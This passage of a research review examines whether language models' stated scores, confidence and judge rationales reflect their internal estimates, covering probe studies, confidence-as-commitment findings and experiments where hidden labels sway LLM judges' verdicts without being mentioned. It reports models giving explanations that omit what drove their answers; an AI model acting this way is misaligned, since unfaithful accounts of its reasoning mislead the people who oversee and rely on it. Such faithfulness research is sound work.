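For the first three models, the distribution contained a preference that was missing from the written grade. Wang and colleagues found the same in separate tests, where the average grade beat the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores calculated from the distribution usually do better. However, weighting made little difference when Girrbach and colleagues compared individual grades with those given by people or GPT-4. The correlation was 0.59 for Phi-4 with either method and fell from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama. The extra detail in the distribution seems to matter most when two responses are close.

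Token probabilities are not always a better guide than the written grade. Qwen3 14B's probability-weighted grades did worse than its written ones, and a probe of its activations did better than both. The probe learned from preference labels based on GPT-4's ratings, so its success shows that Qwen's activations contain enough information to predict those labels, but not that Qwen had formed the same preferences and its grades didn't reflect them.

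### Beliefs in games with hidden information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes with models' answers in a setting much closer to goal recognition. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the same GPT-OSS model that Gusmão and colleagues used. The models played three games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B every round. The model sees the payoffs and past moves but has to infer the opponent's strategy.
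- In an enlarged version of Kuhn Poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of twenty and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in.

The researchers trained probes on activations at the last prompt token, just before the models chose an action. They also asked the models directly for the same hidden information. They called this a verbal probe, although the models didn't always write an estimate.

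| Hidden information | Source of the "verbal" estimate | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | Written probabilities | Internal probe |
| Equilibrium of a matrix game | Written probabilities | Internal probe |
| Opponent's card | Token probabilities | Internal probe |
| Chameleon's identity | Token probabilities | Internal probe |
| Secret word | Token probabilities | Verbal probe |

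An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player could gain by changing only their own. The models wrote numbers only for the equilibrium and the opponent's strategy. The other three tasks compare one internal estimate with another, so they provide weaker evidence about whether a written score is faithful.

The secret word is an exception because the internal measure was much weaker. Sobotka and colleagues compared the model's activations with its representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe. They explain this choice by saying that the words have no natural order, but an ordinary classifier doesn't need one. A more likely obstacle is that the sixteen candidates change with the category, so a probe would have no fixed set of answers to learn. This result therefore doesn't show that the models' outputs could contain more information than their activations.

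The other comparisons favour the probes somewhat, because the probes were trained on games with known answers and the models received no such feedback. To find out whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained a linear predictor directly on the payoffs and past moves. It nearly matched the internal probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium, while the internal probe did much better, so the models must have done some of that calculation themselves.

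#### No room for reasoning

The prompts asked for an answer and told the models "do not say anything else". When the researchers read token probabilities, the models did not write an answer at all. The gap between internal and verbal estimates therefore applies to models answering immediately. They might have reported better estimates after working through the evidence.

Further tests support this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad first, gave much more accurate estimates on almost every task. GPT-5.4 mini, which had no scratchpad, did about as well as the best open model or slightly better. The companies don't provide these models' activations, so it is impossible to tell whether reasoning closed the gap between their internal and written estimates. In the goal recognition study, GPT-4o was in much the same position as the open models here, but GPT-OSS probably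 was not.

The internal estimates also followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's updates and those that Bayes' rule requires. Early in a matrix game, internal estimates followed the rule much more closely than verbal ones. The internal estimates' coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of that game and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. An accurate report of these estimates would therefore have included their errors.

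#### Information the models did not use

To test whether the models acted on the beliefs they represented, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each decoded belief. In about 95 per cent of matrix games, this action would have earned more than the model's own policy. This percentage shows little about the size of the loss, because a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action would gain by always choosing the better one. But the loss was large. Llama's play covered only 34.4 per cent of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap.

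The beliefs did not need to be precise to have this effect, because with two actions a player only has to know whether the opponent's tendency to play A is above or below some threshold. Llama's preference for the letter A accounts for part of its poor play. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Llama still favored the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

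Steering gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses a representation. Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations, for example to shift its estimate of an opponent's card upwards. They then checked whether its actions moved closer to those it chose when the opponent did hold a higher card. In matrix games, the corresponding test succeeded in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Steering gpt-oss in poker worked only about as often as chance. Steering in The Chameleon, which relied on the same untrained measure as the secret-word task, also worked only about as often as chance.

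The direction found by the probe therefore influences actions in matrix games only weakly. The models may convert accurate beliefs into actions badly, or they may act on a broader representation that the probe only partly captures. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs. This suggests that information can be present in a model, or even written in its prompt, without determining the result.

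### Confidence as readiness to commit

A confidence score is supposed to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether it does. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to give that answer to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know".

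Kumaran measured how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. He calculated the same measure for answers that the model later committed to or withheld, then subtracted:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

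Across eight models, four datasets, and variations in the prompt and confidence scale, the average gap was 0.16 for reported confidence and close to zero for token probabilities. In the four models without reasoning, token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for reported confidence.

A positive gap could still arise if confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withholds every answer in which its confidence is below 60 per cent, its confidence will predict that decision perfectly but predict correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of reported confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. If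 token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, this is good evidence that reported confidence also includes something else.

That condition is less certain to hold for reasoning models, because reasoning can inflate token probabilities. Their token probabilities were a worse guide to correctness than their reported confidence in four of seven comparisons. The gap for reported confidence still appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, with a median of 0.16.

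Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after it answered, before it was told that it could withhold the answer. One probe predicted whether Gemma would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations. Steering along a direction specific to reported confidence changed how often Gemma withheld its answers, so the model appears to use the information in that direction.

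The correctness probe did about as well as token probabilities and reported confidence combined, so there was little sign that Gemma's activations contained a much better, unreported estimate of correctness. Its confidence score may reflect an internal state fairly accurately, but that state is mostly about whether Gemma will stand by the answer.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Probes explained 55 per cent of the variation in the model's accuracy and 85 per cent of the variation in its stated confidence, but the directions they found for the two were again perpendicular. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations just before the answer predicted both reported confidence and confidence based on token probabilities, and each contained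 information the other lacked. Those activations separated right from wrong answers only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

Other results seem to give more support for hidden knowledge. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes' confidence estimates were better calibrated than the models' stated confidence in three subject areas. Part of that advantage may come from training, because a probe fitted to known outcomes learns how often the model is right. A fairer comparison would first adjust the stated confidence using the same outcomes.

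### Confidence in the wording of a trace

A reasoning trace also conveys confidence through its wording. "The answer must be 12" sounds surer than "perhaps it is 12". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared this wording with internal confidence at each step of a trace. For step s, they calculated:

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

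D(s) is Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating, from 0 to 1, of how decisive the step sounds, and C(s) is the model's internal confidence, estimated in three ways. The first uses token probabilities, and the second combines them with information from hidden states and earlier steps. For the third, the model continues from the preceding steps ten times, and the estimate is based on how many continuations agree with the original step.

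Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of mathematical, scientific, legal and other reasoning problems. For the two main reasoning models, the overall scores mostly fell between about 0.65 and 0.79, where 1 means a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered only 6.3 per cent of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, yet the average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68. Its average internal confidence was similar, from 0.65 to 0.73 depending on the measure, so both were far too high given its accuracy.

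They also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, using the measure that includes hidden states:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Llama with reasoning training | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.529 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
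| Qwen with reasoning training | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

The training made both models sound much more hesitant, while their internal confidence rose slightly. A reader who trusted the phrases of doubt in these traces would underestimate that confidence. Prompts asking reasoning models to express their uncertainty more faithfully barely changed the average match between expressed and internal confidence.

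However, token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how confident the model is in the claim. A model trained on hesitant traces could assign a probability near 1 to "Wait, let me check" and still have low confidence in its answer. How closely decisiveness matches internal confidence also depends on how researchers convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen 2.5 7B scored well partly because both were near the top of the scale, which doesn't show that they rose and fell together.

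Correlations avoid this problem of scale, and they varied widely. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.631 with confidence based on token probabilities but at only 0.104 with the measure based on repeated continuations. Gani and colleagues conclude that models may not have a single internal uncertainty to put into words. A claim that a score misreports the internal estimate therefore depends on which estimate the researcher chose.

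### A score can fit the trace or the estimate without fitting both

Suppose a model writes that two goals are equally likely because one landmark of each has appeared, and gives each a score of 0.5. If a reliable probe puts the first goal at 0.8, the score follows from the trace but misreports the model's internal estimate. GPT-4o gave "mow" a score of 1.0 even though its stated reasons ruled the word out. That score could still accurately report a strong internal preference for "mow", perhaps due to its place in the list. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because GPT-4o's activations are not public.

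*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a separation of this kind in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast real events from news articles. The researchers removed articles from the prompt. In 23 per cent of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning trace did not change to reflect the missing evidence. Changes in the forecast correlated more strongly with changes in the output of a probe of the model's internal state (0.57) than with changes in the trace (0.22).

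When Sarfati and colleagues instead inserted fabricated evidence, the traces concealed its influence less often, in only 2.9 per cent of cases. It may be easier for a model to mention misleading evidence that is present than to report how much it relied on an article that is now missing.

One could run the same experiment with GPT-OSS-20B on Blocks World problems by removing one observed action and comparing the changes in the scores, the trace and a probe's output. The candidate goals differ between problems, as the secret words did in The Chameleon, so a probe with one fixed output per goal would not work. The probe would have to evaluate each candidate separately, using the activations where the model reads or scores that goal.

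## Reasons and grades when models judge text

An LLM judge is a language model that grades a text or picks the better of two. Its prompt contains the text or texts, often the question being answered, and usually a rubric, which sets out what a good answer must do and may assign points to each part. The judge writes its grade or choice and a rationale, which is a reasoning trace about the strengths and faults of what it read.

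In goal recognition, Bayes' rule gives each goal one correct probability once the problem specifies the prior probabilities and how the agent chooses its actions. When the task is to grade a text, there is often no single correct grade. Suppose an essay argues well but contains two factual errors. One teacher takes off a point for each error and gives it 8 out of 10. Another thinks the errors undermine the argument and gives it 5. Both teachers list the same faults, and neither has made a mistake unless the rubric says how many points to deduct for a factual error. A reader must therefore assume some rule for converting faults into points to call a rationale and a grade inconsistent.

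### Naming a fault without deducting enough for it

School mathematics has unusually exact rubrics. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, sixteen for each of fourteen problems. Experts graded the answers step by step. A second evaluator regraded fifty of them with the same rubric, gave the same grade in 82 per cent of cases, and never differed by two points or more. The four models tested as judges had much lower agreement with the expert grades.

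| Judge | Same grade as the expert | Two or more points away | Four or more points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 20.5% |

In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find some of its properties and prove an inequality about it. Early on, the student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x. The expert treated this mistake as invalidating most of the later work and gave the answer 2 points out of 14. Gemini also labelled the step a "Major Error" in its explanation, but gave the answer 11 points. Its stated reason was that the later work was still logical given the mistake, so it deserved partial credit.

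Another student tried to show that a sequence was geometric by checking only its first few terms, then summed a series incorrectly. Gemini identified both errors and deducted one of seven points for the first part and three of seven for the second. Its total was 10 out of 14, while the expert's was 5.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the problem in these two cases was less with detecting errors than with applying the scoring policy. That seems right, so neither case is a clear mismatch between rationale and grade. The second grade follows exactly from the deductions Gemini listed. A reader who compared Gemini's rationale with its grade, without seeing the expert's, would have little reason to object. GPT-OSS's scores in goal recognition likewise followed from the rules it stated, even though those rules changed between problems.

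The prompt left room for this leniency. It includes instructions to give partial credit and to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. However, it also describes the points as cumulative, so a mark of 3 means that everything up to that step is correct, which favours the expert's strictness. In a third case, Gemini gave full marks to an answer that the expert had graded 9 out of 14. The student had skipped some algebra, and Gemini's stated reason was that a mention of the law of cosines implied the missing steps.

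Gemini's grade differed from the expert's by at least two points on 64 answers. Mao and colleagues attributed 26 of these differences to disagreement over how severely to penalize an error, 20 to gaps in the student's logic, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. They did not count how often Gemini named a fault but penalized it too lightly, so the cases above illustrate this failure but do not show how common it is.

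When Mao and colleagues used a prompt that required Gemini to check each step before grading, its exact agreement with the experts fell slightly, to 35.3 per cent, which suggests that overlooking errors was not the judges' main problem. Showing Gemini two graded answers to the same problem, one good and one poor, also made little difference. An open-ended rubric can't be the whole explanation, because with the same rubrics Gemini matched the experts on 67.6 per cent of solutions written by language models. The models' errors formed tighter, more predictable groups than the students' did, so they may have raised fewer hard questions about partial credit or just been easier to follow.

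### Cues that change the verdict but not the rationale

A judge's rationale can also omit something that affected the verdict. In goal recognition, the order of the candidate goals may have had such an unmentioned effect, but the researchers did not vary it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did vary such a factor in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, which tested six judges from 2024 and 2025. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions with long factual answers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, the prompt gave a made-up label for each text, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

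They define two measures:

verdict shift rate = share of pairs for which swapping the labels changes the verdict

cue acknowledgment rate = share of rationales that explicitly mention the label

Their tables show how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label, which differs slightly from the first definition. If swapping the labels moves 20 verdicts out of 100 towards the newer text and 5 towards the older one, the verdict shift rate is 25 per cent by the definition, but the tables would show 15. The published shifts are therefore minimum estimates of how many verdicts changed.

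These are the results for stories, with shifts in percentage points and mentions as a percentage of rationales:

| Judge | New over old: shift | Mentioned | Human over LLM: shift | Mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 45 | 1.5 | 35 | 6.5 |
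| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

For at least 71 of the 100 pairs, Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended on which one had the 2025 label, yet none of its rationales mentioned a date. This is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than any single goal recognition response, because the experiment shows that the label affected the verdicts.

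Some judges mentioned the labels more often when judging factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its rationales and the author's education in 58 per cent, while Qwen mentioned them in 57 and 76 per cent. The date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively. A mention also does not show that a label had any effect. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 per cent of its rationales for factual answers, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gender labels had little net effect on any judge, and no rationale mentioned them.

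Marioriyad and colleagues treat all the labels as irrelevant, which is fairer for stories than for factual answers. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and expertise is some evidence of accuracy. When GPT-4o compared factual answers, a label naming a human expert gave an answer an 18-point advantage over one from an unknown source, compared with 7 points for a label that just said "human". That preference could be defensible, but a reader would need to know about it, and none of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the source.

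The prompt required the verdict first and then a brief reason, so the reasons are post-hoc explanations. A judge that wrote its reasons first might mention the labels more often, though this experiment did not test that.

### Labels and locked evidence

A label could also change the rationale while the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this in five small judges with seven to nine billion parameters. Most of their tests used two paraphrased summaries by the same language model. Two people who each checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

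- Blind: there are no labels.
- Truth: the labels correctly name the source of each summary, either a language model or an older summarising program.
- Flip: the two labels trade places.
- Placebo: the summaries have official-looking badges that carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge sees the flipped labels, gives a verdict, and then sees the correct ones.

Both paraphrases came from a language model, so the "correct" labels in those tests were correct only by convention. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. Summary 1 had the "language model" label in the truth condition.

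| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly disrupted the verdicts, but every judge still preferred summary 1 after the labels were flipped. This suggests the judges did not simply favour the "language model" label, since that would have moved most verdicts to summary 2. The experiment doesn't explain why they still preferred summary 1.

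The evidence about rationales is weaker. To measure how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning, then calculated:

change = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all the judges and conclude that the explanations changed substantially. But by this formula, a change of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The reported values may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure they also define.

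They also checked whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. On a scale where 0.5 is an even split, the average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the rest. Even Mistral's explanations were closer to the other label slightly more often than not. These results don't show that the judges rewrote their reasons to suit a label, but they don't rule it out.

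The remedy Tapwal and colleagues propose, Proof-Before-Preference, is more persuasive. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with a quotation but giving no verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. Finally, it adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

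Under this protocol, Gemma called 937 of the 1,000 pairs ties when there were no labels, 925 with the correct labels and 923 with the flipped ones. The other judges were just as steady. When the correct labels appeared after the flipped ones, judges changed 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts under the protocol, compared with 76 to 85 per cent with the ordinary prompt.

Asking judges to consider the same four criteria, without locking any notes, did not protect them from the influence of labels. Gemma called 840 pairs ties without labels but only 215 with correct labels. That prompt's output format put the verdict before the explanation, so the difference may come from the order of writing as well as from the lock. The pairs were also nearly identical, so a judge that called everything a tie would have looked resistant to labels. A harder test would use pairs with real differences in quality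 and check whether judges following the protocol still pick the better summary.

### Changing the listed errors

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested rationales more directly by editing them. They studied automatic text-quality metrics, which are judges that list the errors in a text before giving it an overall score from 1 to 5. For each error, the judge quotes a span of text t, explains the problem in a sentence or two, e, and rates its severity a from 1 to 5. The researchers edited this list and had the same model generate the score again. For example, they could make every error one level more severe:

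s′ ~ M(s | x, y, c, {(tᵢ, eᵢ, aᵢ + 1)})

Here M is the judge, x is the source or prompt, y is the text, c is the quality being assessed, and s′ is the new score. The list comes before the score, so the judge can take the edits into account. The most drastic edit added an error of the highest severity that covered the whole text, with an explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text".

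This table shows how often the score changed for one of the three judges, Nemotron 70B:

| Edit | Stories (HANNA) | News summaries (SummEval) | News summaries (QAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ratings raised by 2 | 22% | 28% | 21% |
| Explanations reworded to sound 2 levels worse | 20% | 44% | 29% |
| Both | 26% | 61% | 44% |
| Critical error added | 19% | 66% | 51% |

An unchanged score can be reasonable. A text that already has the lowest score can't go lower, and the rubric does not give the number of points that a severity of 4 should deduct. The judge can also still see the text, so it may reasonably disregard an error that isn't there. Scores that moved in the wrong direction are harder to justify. When the researchers lowered the severity of every error by one level, Nemotron's score for factual accuracy fell in about 10 per cent of the summaries that had originally received the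 top score. Deleting errors also lowered some scores, usually in 1 to 3 per cent of cases but in up to 18 per cent for some combinations of judge and criterion. No sensible rule for converting errors into points would do that, although random variation between runs might explain some of it.

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges respond more to the wording of an explanation than to its severity rating. Their results support this mainly for edits that made errors seem milder. In seven of the nine combinations of judge and dataset, rewording the explanations to make errors sound two levels milder changed more scores than lowering the ratings by two levels. When the edits made errors seem worse, raising the ratings changed more scores than rewording did in seven of the nine combinations.

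GPT-4o seems to have done something similar in goal recognition, where its explanation identified a useful clue but it still gave O and R the same score. It is unclear from that case whether the clue had some influence that the final scores didn't show. One way to find out is to edit the list and generate the score again.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Judges can also reach the right verdict while missing the reasons that matter to people. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this with comparisons for which human experts had written down their reasons. GPT-5 split each expert's comments into separate points, and the researchers kept the comparisons with three to seven of them. Each judge listed five reasons and then gave a verdict. Another model matched the judge's reasons to the expert's, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each reason could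 match only one other, so a single vague complaint could not count several times. For N comparisons:

rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ Sₖ / Hₖ

Sₖ is the highest total match score for comparison k, and Hₖ is the number of reasons the expert gave.

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips that included the idea of playing a game in advance. The expert preferred response B and gave four reasons: response A omitted the name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the expert's, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini scored zero because it praised B's emoji and its heading, which mentioned the character limit.

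Across the full test, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. That score is slightly better than it sounds, because five reasons can't fully match a list of six or seven, and two experts might choose different reasons for the same verdict.

Despite its name, rationale consistency does not measure whether a verdict follows from the judge's stated reasons, or whether those reasons produced it. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but o3-mini may actually have preferred B because of its emoji. If so, its rationale was faithful and revealed a poor way of judging.

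#### Rewarding the reasons during training

Wang and colleagues then trained two versions of a judge by reinforcement learning. The first earned a reward for the right verdict alone, while the second earned that reward multiplied by another for matching the expert's reasons, especially near the top of the list. Both learned to choose the right response about equally well during training, but rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 in the first and rose to 0.37 in the second. The gain barely carried over to creative writing, where the second version scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 before training.

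Training also changed the content of the rationales. Before training, 17.8 per cent of the reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. According to Wang and colleagues, this share rose to 62.0 per cent with the verdict-only reward and fell to 0.05 per cent with the combined one. The judges apparently gave fewer good reasons when the reward didn't depend on them.

Rewarding human-like reasons could make rationales more convincing but no more faithful. The gains seem to go beyond wording, however, because the combined reward also improved accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate set of difficult comparisons. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 82.0 per cent with the combined reward, up from 75.7 per cent with the verdict-only reward.

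The verdict and the rationale conflicted in 0.9 per cent of cases when the rewards were multiplied, compared with 16.5 per cent when they were added, so the training method evidently affects how often such conflicts occur. If a judge scores 0.6 for its reasons but picks the wrong response, the product is zero, whereas the sum is still 0.6. GPT-4o's score for "mow" involved a similar conflict, as the stated reasons pointed away from the answer.

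### Whether explanations support verdicts and ratings

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited this kind of conflict. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, checked answers to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each critique and decided whether it supported the judge's verdict. The researchers made each comparison in eight settings, which combined two judges, two subjects and two models that wrote the answers.

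In seven of the eight settings, critiques supported true-or-false verdicts more often than they supported ratings from 0 to 10. One would expect this if converting critiques into points causes some of the mismatches. A critique that identifies a missing warning clearly supports "false" for a criterion that requires the warning, but it is compatible with either a 3 or a 6.

In seven of the eight settings, critiques also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues count this as better quality, and verdict-first judgements were also the most accurate in five settings. But a model can fit a critique to a verdict it has already given, so the higher agreement is not evidence that the critiques are more faithful. The auditor is also a language model, closely related to one of the judges, and may miss some of the same errors as that judge.

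Assessing all the criteria in a single response made the smaller judge's critiques much less likely to support its verdicts. It also made that judge more likely to mark criteria as met, particularly those early or in the middle of the list. The effects on GPT-OSS-20B were smaller and mixed. A goal recogniser also scores a long list of candidates in one response, so it may have the same problem.

### Setting the points in advance

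Some of these failures would disappear if the rubric fixed the conversion from faults to points. Zhang and colleagues calculate a grade from true-or-false verdicts with a formula:

grade = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third, its grade is 0.7. With fixed weights, a judge that recognised a fault could no longer choose how much to deduct for it. Gemini made that choice when it graded the students' exams. Terentowicz and colleagues describe an existing metric, TIGERScore, that adds up the penalties for the errors it lists. Its score always follows from the list but agrees less well with human judgements. Some of what people value in a text may be hard to express as a sum of separate faults.

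A formula doesn't settle what counts as meeting a criterion. Zhang and colleagues repeated their judgements with instructions to be strict, neutral or lenient, because a judge's verdict on the same answer can change when only the threshold changes. A formula also wouldn't remove the influence of an unmentioned cue. If a date makes a story seem better written, it can change the verdict on each criterion, just as a goal's place in the list could change a model's rating of each action. The final grade would follow exactly from those verdicts, but the reasons still wouldn't mention the date.

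## Tests of whether a reasoning trace accounts for a score

Reading a trace can't show that its reasons produced the score, so researchers have to test this experimentally. They may ask a reader to predict the model's other answers from its explanation, add a hint to the prompt, reverse the question, or alter a step in the reasoning. They designed most of these tests for questions with a few fixed answers, so the tests need some adaptation for scores.

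### Predicting other answers from an explanation

The easiest test is to hide the score and have a reader try to recover it from the trace. A reader can do this with GPT-OSS's count of matching facts but not with GPT-4o's explanation for "cash". Passing the test shows only that the trace is consistent with the score, not that the model used the trace to produce it.

A stronger check uses the explanation to predict what the model will do with a different input. If a model diagnosed a patient mainly by age, and its explanation mentions this, a reader should be better at predicting its diagnosis of an older patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure on this idea:

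1. A model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the second case. It does so once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which settles whether each prediction was right.

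The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 0.3. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSG between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent. Average NSG was highest for diabetes diagnoses, at 42.8 per cent, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent.

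Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle can't account for both choices, and the explanation did not mention sex.

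Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors give the wrong answer after seeing it. The rate of such explanations was 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B and 12.9 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest models they list, and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent for eight others, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these predictions might have been wrong even without the explanation, in which case it was unhelpful rather than misleading.

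A good prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model's own process. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
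| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. That seems right, but the advantage is small. Explanations from a model that knew nothing about how the original model had reached its answer gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of an NSG score may therefore reflect sensible reasons that many models would share.

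Random variation also limits the score, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from run to run, however faithful its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated that NSG could reach at most 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured scores were almost equal, at 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, but Qwen's was 46 per cent of its estimated maximum and Gemma's was 38 per cent.

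The formula extends to scores. One minus accuracy is the error rate, so NSG equals 1 − (error with explanation / error without). For a goal recogniser, the error can be the average distance between the predicted and actual scores. If readers' predictions are off by an average of 0.20 without the explanation and 0.15 with it, NSG is 0.25.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the trace

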